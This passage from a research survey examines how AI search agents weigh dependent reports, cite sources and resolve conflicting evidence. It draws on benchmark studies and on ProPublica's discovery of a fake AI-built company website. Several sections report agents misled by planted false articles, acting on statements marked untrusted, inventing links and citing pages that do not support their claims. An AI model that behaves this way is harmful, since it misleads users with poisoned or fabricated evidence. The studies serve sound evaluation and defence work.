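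Another experiment by Metales and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave four models false claims about invented people, along with one or more news reports, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the percentage of false claims each model accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
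| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three outlets, each with its own wording | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one wire story | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |

Repeating a claim within one outlet made phi4 more likely to accept it, but not Llama. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after reading it once, so copies could hardly raise its acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the four at discounting exact copies, yet it accepted every claim when three outlets worded it differently, even though an outlet can reword a story without doing any reporting of its own. All four models are old or small, and the claims were about invented people, so the models had nothing to check them against. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a current search agent would perform.

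Ordinary duplicate-detection software has trouble with rewording too. The program that Metales and colleagues used found 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that an AI model had rewritten. They did better by counting the names, dates and figures in an article that an earlier one lacked, since a reporter who has found another witness usually has new details to include. This method caught 91 per cent of the same rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17 per cent of the pairs in which journalists had worked from the same original source, because journalists tend to add their own details. A developer could use the method to remove obvious copies, but not to certify that the remaining articles are independent.

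### Telling the model where reports came from

An agent that learns that several reports share an origin should count them as one source. The last row of the table shows two ways that models failed to do this. Llama and phi4 ignored the note about the wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that carried the note, including the true ones, although it had accepted 64 per cent of the false claims based on one report with no note.

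A model can also recognise that sources share an origin but fail to account for this when weighing the evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 medical papers, some of which reported the same clinical trial. When asked directly, the model identified the paper with independent evidence in ten out of ten runs on each of three sets. When a separate prompt asked it to weigh the evidence, it gave a second paper from the same trial too much credit in five out of five runs. In later tests, an instruction to group the papers by study cut this error from four times in five to none. All of these tests used a small number of runs.

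Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, studied a simpler kind of provenance, a label in the prompt that marks a statement as trusted or untrusted. Five open-weight models chose an agent's next action in 450 tasks, for example whether to exchange an item or cancel the order. Changing only the label changed 5.4 per cent of the decisions when the statement contradicted the right answer, and 1.7 per cent when the statement supported that answer.

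The models in the audit still gave too much weight to statements marked untrusted. They made errors in 6.7 per cent of decisions without the contradicting statement, and in 9.5 per cent when it was present and marked untrusted. Those prompts included a rule about which sources the agent could rely on. Without the rule, the error rate with an untrusted statement was 14.9 per cent. This suggests that agents need more than better information about origins, since these models sometimes acted on a statement they had just read was untrustworthy. The audit doesn't show whether an agent can work out such a label for itself from a web page.

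The newest models are much better at weighing reports that depend on one another. Shao and colleagues told four models exactly how much the reports in each puzzle depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. They valued three agreeing reports from one source at 1.70, and the exact answer was 1.702. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three pure copies as about 2.9 reports, and GPT-6 Luna barely changed its estimate from the starting odds.

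The same experiment also shows that the newsroom rule of counting each source once can make answers worse. Shao and colleagues told the models in the prompt to use only the first report from each source. In puzzles where reports from the same source had unrelated errors, Opus and Sol followed the rule in all 744 cases and did worse because they discarded four good reports out of six. Similarly, if three reporters at one newspaper each interview a different witness, their stories together provide more evidence than any one of them.

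For the leading models, the harder part is probably finding out how reports depend on one another. Shao and colleagues supplied this information, but the web usually doesn't. Adding more agents may not help much, because Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones. People also mistake agreement for independent support, which economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the idea to someone who combines their own judgment with an AI's and overlooks what the two have in common. For example, someone who reads a company's website and then asks an AI about the company may get an answer based on the same website.

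### The oil company with 850 employees

Reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, ran into this problem in the summer of 2026. They were about to publish an investigation of America First Refining, a Texas refinery start-up that had secretly received investment from Donald Trump Jr. They had spent weeks going through lawsuits, property records and company registrations to learn about its chief executive, John Calce. He appeared to be an obscure entrepreneur who had tried and failed for years to fund one refinery.

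As a last check, they looked up another company he had incorporated, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. Its website described a business with more than 850 employees, six hubs around the world and storage for 28 million barrels of oil. One of the reporters felt a "brief flash of panic", thinking they had missed it.

Google seemed to confirm what the website said. A search for the company produced a long AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google puts above its results, which presented the business as real. When the reporter searched for an award that the company claimed to have won, the AI Overview listed Brownsville among the "recent notable recipients" and said the award recognised its rapid expansion. Anyone comparing Google's answers with the detailed company website would have found that they agreed, but as far as the reporters could tell, all of the information came from the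 website.

The reporters broke the loop by checking details that the website's author would have had trouble faking elsewhere. They searched for the chief executive, Sarah Jenkins, and the chief technology officer, David Chen, and found neither. Both names are common, so they tried a more distinctive one, Dr Sofia Rossi, the vice president for sustainability, and again found nothing. The executives' LinkedIn links were dead. The company's Texas phone numbers were also listed online for a Houston baklava caterer, a Dallas-area taxi service and a doctor's office. The reporters called those numbers, then the ones for the Netherlands, Singapore and China, and none worked.

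Next they read the website's source code and found a leftover message about an unfinished feature: "You can request it in your next prompt!" The domain registration showed that the site dated from that year and led them to Hostinger, a company that sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month.

Hostinger took the site down after ProPublica asked about it. A lawyer for America First Refining had already written to Hostinger to say that the refinery company had no connection with the site and had not allowed it to use the company's address. ProPublica never learned who made the site or why, and gave it one paragraph in the finished story. Google said that AI Overviews give reliable information for the vast majority of queries, but that for uncommon search terms there may be no good material to find. That is a fair description of the weakness, because a false claim about an obscure company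 may be the only information available, without the thousands of competing pages that a famous company would have. A BBC reporter's invented article about his own hot-dog eating got into answers from Google's AI and ChatGPT in the same way.

A search agent could carry out most of these checks. Looking up names, phone numbers and a domain registration takes a few tool calls, although an agent that reads pages as plain text would miss the message in the source code, and most agents can't telephone Rotterdam. But the agent would need a reason to run these checks. The reporters had one because the website contradicted weeks of their own research. An agent simply asked about the company would have started with the website and what Google repeated from it. It could also easily have moved on from a failed search for Dr Rossi to a query that returned something, instead of treating the failure as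 evidence. Even the state's company register would have seemed to support the website, because Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals is a real registered company.

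## Do cited sources support the claims?

Suppose a search agent had written that Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals employs more than 850 people and linked to the company's website. The link would have worked until Hostinger took the site down. The page was about the company and gave the same number, which originated there as far as ProPublica's reporters could tell. The citation would have passed most of the tests that researchers run, although the 850 employees almost certainly didn't exist.

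A full check of a citation has to answer five questions. A citation can pass on some of them and fail on others.

| Level | Question | Example of a failure | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does the link lead to a real page? | An invented address on a real news site | A lot, because software can do most of the work |
| Topic | Is the page about the same subject? | A sentence on Apple's revenue that links to a review of its phones | A fair amount, using AI judges |
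| Support | Does the page back the claim? | A date that differs from the one on the page | A lot, but by rules that vary from test to test |
| Origin | Did the claim begin on this page? | A news story about a court ruling, cited in place of the ruling | Little, and mostly by indirect signs |
| Truth | Is the origin right? | The Brownsville website | Mainly on short questions with known answers |

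### Invented links

Before testing urlhealth as a remedy, Rao and colleagues checked the links that ten models and agents gave when answering 100 research questions. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine had no copy of it, and by that definition each system invented between 3.0 and 13.3 per cent of its links. The rate was 10.7 per cent for the two deep research agents together and 4.8 per cent for the eight models that ran a simpler search.

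The combined figure is a poor guide to deep research in general because Google's agent dominates the total, with 113 links per question compared with 41 for OpenAI's. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented 13.3 per cent of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5 per cent, which is below the average for the simpler models. At these rates, a typical Gemini report contained about 15 invented links and a typical OpenAI report one or two. Both agents are 2025 products, and both companies have since released newer models.

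Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may have cited only addresses it had visited, but they couldn't see inside it to check. Another 6.6 per cent of its links were dead but had copies in the archive, so the pages had once existed. Every dead link from four of OpenAI's simpler search models was missing from the archive, which suggests that these models were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results.

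The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never saved would count as invented. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they gave the benefit of the doubt to sites that block automated visitors, but the gaps in the archive raise the rates. Those gaps probably don't explain the difference between 13.3 and 3.5 per cent, though they might explain the smaller differences between models.

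They also tested three search models, two of them newer than any of the first ten, on 168,021 links across 32 academic and professional fields. The share of dead links, whether invented or out of date, was 4.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 9.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's share ranged from 4.0 per cent in mathematics to 17.4 per cent in medicine. Dead links are the easiest citation problem to fix, because developers can remove most of them with a tool such as urlhealth.

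### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, went further and asked whether the pages supported the claims. They ran 14 models as research agents, fetched every page the agents cited, and had an AI judge decide whether each page was on the topic and whether it backed the sentence. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and more than 80 per cent of citations were relevant, but citation support ranged from 39 to 77 per cent. These are seven of the 11:

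| Model | Link works (%) | Page is relevant (%) | Page supports the claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

Fewer than half of the pages GPT-5.4 linked to supported the sentence that cited them, even though only one link failed in 2,159 checks and nearly all the pages were on the right subject. Newer models sometimes scored lower than older ones, with GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 well below Opus 4.5. The same paper also reports that support fell as agents made more tool calls.

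Several features of the test probably make its support figures lower than a human reader's would be. Most importantly, the test applies a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no link of its own. Suppose an agent writes that lawyers filed *Vergara v. California* in 2012, that David Welch paid for it, and that it cost more than a million dollars, with one link after the third sentence. If the page mentions only the cost, the agent scores one out of three, though many readers would take the link to cover only the cost.

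The test also scores each sentence-link pair separately, so a sentence that takes Welch's name from one page and the cost from another could fail twice, even though the two pages together support all of it. For the relevance check, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, which is less than a thousand words. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether the support check had the same limit. If it did, any fact further down the page would have counted as unsupported.

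The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes, because the share of questions on which each model produced a cited report (83.3, 93.3 or 96.7 per cent, for example) fits 30 questions per model but not 130. The models ran inside the researchers' own agent, with instructions on how to cite and how much to search, so the results may not carry over to the products these companies sell.

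Other researchers match links to sentences by meaning. In *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a language model looks for earlier sentences that an unlinked sentence depends on, and the test uses those sentences' links. This helps when a conclusion restates a claim that the report gave a source for ten paragraphs earlier, but it adds another step at which a model can be wrong.

Looking for the claim's number on the page takes less work, but it is unreliable. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, labelled 211 numerical claims by hand and found 158 of them traceable. Simple number matching accepted nearly all of the traceable claims, but also 87 to 95 per cent of those with the wrong source or none, because long documents contain so many numbers that one often matches by chance. Comparing the words around the number worked much better. Of the claims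 that passed this check, 92 per cent were traceable, though it missed 40 per cent of the traceable ones.

### The wrong date for a competition inquiry

In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) at the bank JPMorganChase had four deep research agents write investment reports on large American companies. According to one report, the Competition and Markets Authority, the British regulator, accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace in February 2024 and closed its investigation. The report linked to the regulator's own page on the case, where the timetable shows that the regulator published its decision and closed the investigation on 3 November.

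The sentence cited the regulator's own record, which is about as good a source as a fact-checker could want. It was right that the regulator accepted commitments and closed the case, but it gave the wrong date. Anyone who opened the page could have corrected the date in a minute. An investor who trusted the sentence would have believed that Amazon was still under investigation at the start of 2024.

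Haque and colleagues describe two other failures. One report correctly said that the software company Synopsys was buying Ansys for about $35 billion, but it linked to a press release page that didn't exist and had no copy in the Wayback Machine. Another correctly said that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares, but the page it cited didn't mention the number of shares.

Onweller and colleagues' support test gives a zero whether the page contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain. All three of these citations would probably get a zero, but only the Amazon inquiry sentence is false. Support scores therefore can't be converted into error rates without knowing how many failed citations are attached to false sentences. If these three were typical, a support score of 50 per cent would mean that about 17 per cent of the cited sentences were false, but nobody has shown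 that they are. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents' evidence, recommends recording contradiction separately from lack of support, which would make error rates easier to estimate.

Agents sometimes find good evidence for a claim but don't cite it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared claims in chatbots' answers with the pages they cited and the other pages in their search results, and found that some claims were supported only by the uncited pages. ChatGPT's claims of this kind were nearly as accurate as its properly cited ones, scoring 3.33 for factuality against 3.47. Readers still can't check them without repeating the search.

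### Four agents and two firms of analysts

Haque and colleagues sorted each agent's claims into three groups, which is more informative than a single score. The first group had support in the cited source. The second was missing from it, and the third had links that were too general, changed too often or didn't open. These are the results for reports in the style of one of the two analyst firms, Firm B:

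| Agent | Supported (%) | Not in the cited source (%) | Could not be checked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.0 | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| Perplexity | 81.0 | 17.2 | 1.7 |
| Gemini | 45.0 | 11.7 | 43.3 |
| Grok | 40.6 | 45.7 | 13.7 |

Gemini and Grok have similar support scores for different reasons. Gemini's claims were missing from their sources about as rarely as OpenAI's, but it often gave links that couldn't be used to check the claim. The pages Grok cited usually opened but often didn't contain the claim. A developer would fix Gemini's problem by requiring more specific links, and Grok's by checking each sentence against the page it cites. In the style of the other firm, Firm A, the four support scores were 86.0, 75.6, 69.6 and 53.2 per cent, in the same order.

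Haque and colleagues also checked the professional analysts' own reports, but because analysts often give no citations, they had GPT-5.2 search the web for evidence on each claim. For Firm A, it confirmed 75.9 per cent of claims, couldn't verify 19.4 per cent and marked 4.7 per cent as errors. Some of these "errors" came from rounding or conflicting sources. One was a statement that Johnson & Johnson had bought Momenta Pharmaceuticals for $6 billion, when the press release gave $6.5 billion. For Firm B, the three published figures are 51.1, 2.3 and 2.3 per cent. These add up to 55.7 rather than 100, so at least one of them must be wrong.

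OpenAI's 86.0 per cent is not evidence that its agent was more accurate than Firm A's analysts, who scored 75.9, because the agent's claims had to match one particular page, while the analysts' could match anything on the web. Analysts also use private data that no web search would find. The 4.7 per cent is closer to a rate of false statements than any of the agents' figures, but Haque and colleagues didn't calculate an equivalent for the agents.

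Medical papers are a better comparison because they cite sources. About 17 per cent of their quotations are wrong in some way, and 14 to 17 per cent of the OpenAI agent's claims lacked support. The scoring rules differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the best of these 2025 agents was already in the range of published professional work on this one measure. The other three were mostly worse. The agents' links also make their claims easier to check than the analysts' prose does. A client can check the date of the Amazon inquiry with one click, but would have to search for a source for the Momenta price.

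OpenAI's agent had the best citation support but tied with Grok for the lowest analysis score, 2.02. GPT-5 graded the reports from 1 to 4 on coverage, coherence, assumptions and depth. Firm A's analysts had the highest average at 2.84, followed by Gemini at 2.31.

### The same products on other tests, and newer ones

Haque and colleagues also reprint results from DeepResearch Bench, the set of general research questions that Rao and colleagues used. On its citation test, Perplexity scored 90.2, Grok 83.6, Gemini 81.4 and OpenAI 78.0. OpenAI's agent scored lowest of the four on this test but highest on investment reports, and Grok's score was about twice its score in the style of Firm B. The companies may have updated their products between the tests, and financial claims contain many exact figures that are easy to get wrong. Still, differences this large are a good reason to distrust any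 single percentage for how well AI in general cites its sources.

The best available results for more recent products come from *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine systems on 40 tasks. ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86.1 out of 100 for evidence, Kimi Researcher 76.6, Claude Research with Opus 5 69.6 and Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash 46.1. An AI judge graded each report against a list of criteria and compared it with the other systems' reports. The judge looked up only the claims that seemed likely to affect the result, so the scores don't measure what percentage of a system's citations support its claims.

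The judge was also least reliable on evidence. A person compared 80 pairs of reports, choosing the better one or calling a tie. The judge made the same choice 58.75 per cent of the time on evidence, compared with 86.25 per cent on overall quality. The 40-point gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is probably real, but the order of systems with closer scores is less certain.

### Do agents reach the original source?

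*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports an early test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Pasting an excerpt into Google brought up the original article in the first three results, but the tools still invented links and cited syndicated or copied versions. A licensing deal with a publisher didn't guarantee that a chatbot would cite it correctly. Tools such as Grok-2 are long out of date, but in few later tests has the correct page been so clearly defined.

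*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest recent equivalent. Over two weeks in February 2026, the researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on each day's BBC stories. Grok 4 cited the BBC for 28.5 per cent of its answers, GPT-5 for 0.2 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet for none. Claude still got 90.4 per cent of the questions right and GPT-5 85.0 per cent, so they must have found most of the facts elsewhere.

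This is weak evidence that Claude and GPT-5 were careless about citing original sources. The BBC tells AI companies' crawlers not to access its site and has threatened legal action, so a chatbot that complies can't cite it. Grok may have cited the BBC more often only because it complied less. The BBC is also often not the original source. For example, one question was how many detainees had moved from Syria to Iraq, a number that the BBC's Arabic service had attributed to a spokesman. A chatbot that cited the spokesman's own statement would have been closer to the original source but would not have counted as citing the BBC.

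Other studies classify the sources cited instead of tracing individual claims to them. Wilde and colleagues sort citations into six types, one of which is "primary". Haque and colleagues sort websites into high-trust and low-trust lists. They found that 83 to 88 per cent of OpenAI's citations went to high-trust sites, compared with 55 to 65 per cent of Grok's. The high-trust list includes both the American regulator's archive of company filings and the broadcaster CNBC, so an agent gets the same credit for citing a news story about Apple's revenue as for citing Apple's filed accounts.

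You often can't tell from a website's name whether a cited page is good evidence for a claim. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the sites that Google's AI summaries cited were more credible on average than the ordinary results on the same page, but the three they cited most were YouTube, Wikipedia and Facebook. A YouTube video, for example, may be the original recording of a speech or a stranger's account of it.

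Agents can find primary literature when a field has plenty of it. In a small trial in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, the deep research tools of ChatGPT and Claude cited only primary research articles across nine runs. But research articles repeat one another's findings, usually in their introductions, and the trial didn't check whether each cited article was the original source of the claim.

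Some cited pages are unlikely to be the original source of their claims. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimates that about 16 per cent of the sources that AI search engines cited on politics, health and the environment were AI-generated. Such a page may be accurate, but the program that wrote it didn't conduct interviews or take measurements, so its facts came from somewhere else. An agent that cites the page hasn't traced those facts to their original source.

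Even a well-chosen page that supports a claim may not settle whether the claim is true. In one of Suzgun and colleagues' examples, a Hindi BBC article put Indian sailors at 7 per cent of the world's merchant crews, while English-language shipping sites put them at 10 to 12 per cent. The chatbots answered from the English sites and were marked wrong because the test treated the BBC's figure as correct. A citation check would have found nothing wrong with their answers. To do better, a chatbot would have had to notice that the figures disagreed and find out why.

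## What agents do when sources disagree

Two sources may give different figures for Indian sailors because one is old, one is wrong, or they count different people. An investigator has to find out why they differ before choosing one figure or reporting both.

### Four reasons for a disagreement

In the simplest case, one source is out of date. A county may have changed its poll closing time, and an old news story will still give the previous one. The investigator compares the dates, looks for the current official page and reports the new time.

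Dates may not help when a source was wrong from the start, so the investigator goes back to the original record. Anyone could have checked the date of the Amazon inquiry this way. Knowing how the mistake arose also helps, as it did with PolitiFact's error about the Nobel ceremony.

Sometimes sources disagree and both are right. Statcounter's web traffic data and the Japanese regulator's phone survey could give the iPhone different shares because they measure different things. The investigator has to learn what each source counted and which count fits the question. Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle a dispute, such as the one over whether Kennedy's back brace contributed to his death. An honest answer then gives the main positions, who holds them and why.

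Errors are the easiest of these to test, because a researcher who plants one knows the right answer in advance.

### One false article in an invented world

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) used GPT-5 to generate four small internets set in the future. Together they had 77 websites and 15,476 articles about laws, companies and court cases that don't exist, so a model couldn't answer from memory. About 43 per cent of the sites were unreliable by design. The researchers removed any question GPT-5 could answer at least twice in four attempts without searching, which left 587 questions.

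Six models answered each question ten times in each of two conditions. In up to 100 rounds, they could open any article and run searches that returned ten results each. The search engine worked normally in one condition. In the other, the first search also returned a false article, written for that question, at the top of the list. The articles with correct information were still there.

One question was about the maximum penalty for deploying an unlicensed autonomous agent in regulated financial markets. At least four articles gave the right answer, $2.5 million per violation. The planted article, on a site that read like a conspiracy blog, gave $8.7 million. It cited an invented review and claimed that the lower figure came from a draft that legislators had later amended, which made the false figure look like an update. An investigator would have looked for the enacted law or for another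 mention of the review. GPT-4o searched once, read the planted article and answered $8.7 million with 90 per cent confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including correct ones, and still gave the false figure.

Across all the questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 per cent without the false article to 18.2 per cent with it. It made almost the same number of tool calls in both conditions, an average of 6.45 without the article and 6.61 with it, so contradictions rarely led it to search much further. The models' stated confidence stayed high even as their accuracy fell sharply.

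People using the same search tool scored 98 per cent without the false article and 93 per cent with it. They didn't know which condition they were in. Their instructions warned them that some articles might be plausible but false. The models' prompt contained a similar warning and also advised comparing several sources, so the warning is unlikely to explain the gap between people and models.

The human figures are much less certain than the models', because they come from only 50 questions about one of the four worlds. People also answered each question in both conditions. If the same person answered both times, they may have remembered the right answer when the false article appeared. Shah and Ozgur offer the result only as proof that the questions were answerable.

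The models' results have limits too. GPT-5 got a third of the questions wrong even without the planted article, so the article can't explain the whole gap between GPT-5 and people. Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right with or without the article, so they may have failed for other reasons, such as difficulty with the search tool. All six models date from 2024 and 2025, and they had only a short general prompt, without the tailored instructions or separate checks that a commercial product might add.

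### The same weakness in newer models

*DRNoise* (July 2026) found similar failures in newer models. To answer each of its 100 questions, an agent must combine information from records such as ledgers, rosters and delivery logs. One question asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document names the supplier, but two separate sets of records each lead to Brindle Components. The researchers then added a short trade-publication article that named Orison Fabrication instead.

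| Test | Model | Correct without the false page (%) | Correct with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| Shah and Ozgur | o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| Shah and Ozgur | o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 |
| Shah and Ozgur | GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| *DRNoise* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 |
| *DRNoise* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 |
| *DRNoise* | MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 |
| *DRNoise* | GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 |

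Shah and Ozgur suggest that models rely too heavily on the top result, but they didn't test other positions. *DRNoise* didn't fix the false page's position in the results, and Chen and colleagues found that rank did not significantly affect how often planted pages misled Gemini 3 Flash. More probably, the false page misleads agents because it offers a complete answer, while they have to assemble the true one. When *DRNoise* replaced one set of records with a report that stated the right answer, GPT-5.4 got 63 questions right despite the false page, up from 12 in the comparison run.

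GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every run, but the false article seems to have made it stop searching sooner. It searched 4.5 times on average, compared with 7.1 without the article, and found a complete set of records in 16 runs instead of 45. It could usually weigh the evidence when it had all of it. When the researchers gave it all the records at once, it answered every question correctly, and it still got 91 right after they added the false article.

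A small calculation shows how much early stopping can matter. Suppose an agent needs *m* more searches to disprove a false answer, and has a probability *s* of stopping before each one. If it accepts the false answer whenever it stops early, it will be wrong with probability:

1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*m*</sup>

If an agent has three searches left and a 30 per cent chance of stopping before each, it will be wrong 66 per cent of the time, even if it always answers correctly after completing all three. *DRNoise* proves that such an agent is possible, but doesn't estimate these probabilities for real agents.

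A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two sets of instructions that explained the difference between a summary and the underlying records raised it to 67 and 64, but the researchers wrote them knowing what the trap was.

*DRNoise* is harder than most research in one respect, because on the real web somebody has often stated the right answer directly. Agents from companies outside these tests may also do much better. Neither test included a Claude model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all the pages that Chen and colleagues planted.

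### Does it help to know who published a page?

In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether background on conflicting sources helps models choose between them. They collected 611 real claims that Google's top ten results appeared to both support and refute. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had retired from international football over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The search results included a BBC story and a contradicting one from Mehr News Agency, which a media-ratings website considers untrustworthy.

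Three small open-weight models judged the claims, with and without the ratings website's information about each source. Accuracy is a poor measure here because 486 of the claims (79.5 per cent) were false, so a program that rejected every claim would have been right 79.5 per cent of the time. Ge and colleagues also used a score that gives true and false claims equal weight. When the models answered directly, adding the source information next to each passage raised this score from 66.1 to 68.0 for LLaMA-3.1 and from 70.8 to 73.1 for Mistral.

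Using the ratings earlier in the process didn't help. Removing sources with poor ratings changed those two models' scores by less than a point, and ranking passages partly by credibility lowered them by about three points. A reputable page may contain little about the claim. Removing every disreputable page can also leave the model without the false story that a correction addresses.

Background didn't clearly help people either. Four language-technology researchers were right 49.5 per cent of the time without it and 50.3 per cent with it, and they often answered "unsure". They judged only ten claims each, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. These results also suggest that the 93 per cent in Shah and Ozgur's test isn't a general measure of human skill, because real claims with conflicting coverage can be much harder to judge than claims about an invented world where several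 articles agree on the truth.

### When the evidence isn't good enough

An investigator can also decline to answer. To test whether agents do this, *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine with a program that writes a new document for every search. The researchers could make these documents false, irrelevant, or true but apparently from a disreputable website. Twelve systems, most of them built on small models, answered 400 questions under seven conditions.

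Their scoring gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Declining to answer earns more credit the worse the documents were, for example 0.5 if half of them were false and they had no other fault. When every document had one of the three faults, GPT-5-nano at medium effort answered only 41 per cent of questions correctly, down from 83 per cent, but its score stayed at about 0.84 because it mostly avoided wrong answers. Search-R1, an open-weight agent, scored 0.37 because it usually gave a confident wrong answer instead of declining.

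The score is generous in one way, since it counts an agent that uses up its 100 tool calls as having declined. GPT-5-mini at high effort ran out of calls in 62.7 per cent of runs when the documents looked disreputable, compared with 32.0 per cent when they didn't. In those runs, a user would have waited a long time and got no answer, even though the documents were true. Search-R1 was right about 80 per cent of the time whether the documents looked reputable or not. That did no harm here, but it suggests that the agent took little account of where its information came from.

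False documents on the right subject were harder to reject than irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, another open-weight research agent, gave wrong answers in 59.1 per cent of runs when every document was false and 33.8 per cent when every document was irrelevant. But models sometimes answered correctly from memory despite false documents. GPT-5-mini at medium effort got 60 per cent of the easier set of questions right when every document was false.

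The condition in which about half the documents were false comes closest to ordinary disagreement. The true documents drew on the same evidence, while the false ones did not share a common account, so an agent could search several times and keep the answer that recurred. This strategy would fail if someone had planted false pages that agreed with one another. *DeepStress* also returned only one document per search, so no agent had to compare conflicting results from a single search.

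### Questions with more than one side

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues tested AI search products in August 2025 on 168 questions about public controversies. Many questions lean to one side, for example by asking why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for each side, and a one-sided answer as overconfident if its tone was strongly confident.

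| Product and mode | One-sided (%) | Overconfident (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, ordinary search | 90.4 | 70.7 |
| Perplexity, ordinary search | 83.4 | 81.6 |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7 | 15.2 |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1 | 11.2 |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 |

The deep research reports were much more cautious in tone than the ordinary search answers, but most still gave only one side. For example, when the researchers asked GPT-5's deep research both versions of the same question, it wrote two one-sided reports that took opposite sides. An analyst who followed ODNI's rule on alternatives would have written much the same report both times. One product, YouChat's ARI, included both sides every time, but its own sources did not support 63 per cent of its relevant statements.

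The measure is crude because an answer can pass with one token sentence for the other side, or fail for giving only the side that the evidence supports. Someone who asks why something can't be done may also just want the reasons. An AI judge rated confidence, and its scores correlated fairly well with those of two people (0.72). These products have changed since, so the percentages are mainly useful for comparing the two modes.

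### A reward for handling conflicts well

Zhao and colleagues' reward model, which checks whether sources are independent, also evaluates how an answer handles conflicts between them. It ignores differences in wording or detail. If the sources contradict each other, the answer must say so, name at least two of them and state what each claims, so an answer that only says "some sources say yes, others say no" fails.

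The agent must then give a good reason for preferring one source. It can consider each source's authority, whether its information is outdated, whether it defines terms as the question does, and whether it confirms a fact or only predicts one. The agent can also decline to choose if it explains what evidence is missing.

An audit of the 256 correct answers from Tencent's assistant found that 32 ignored a conflict between sources and 16 mentioned one without properly saying which source claimed what. Only five handled a conflict well enough to pass every step of the audit. There may have been more conflicts, because the audit stopped at each answer's first failure, and 112 answers failed on citations or independence before it checked for conflicts.

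Because real examples were scarce, Zhao and colleagues made their own. They took real questions and search results, added conflicting documents where needed, and rewrote the answers to fail at a chosen step. They then trained a small model on these examples, first to imitate a larger model's judgments and then with rewards for correct verdicts. Its accuracy at finding the step where an answer failed rose from 38.3 to 83.9 per cent.

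The researchers then used this model to train another model to write answers. An answer that first fails at step *y* scores (*y* − 1)/6, and one that passes every step scores 1. An answer that ignores a conflict fails at step 4 and scores 0.5, one that doesn't say which source claims what scores 0.67, and one that chooses badly between the sources scores 0.83.

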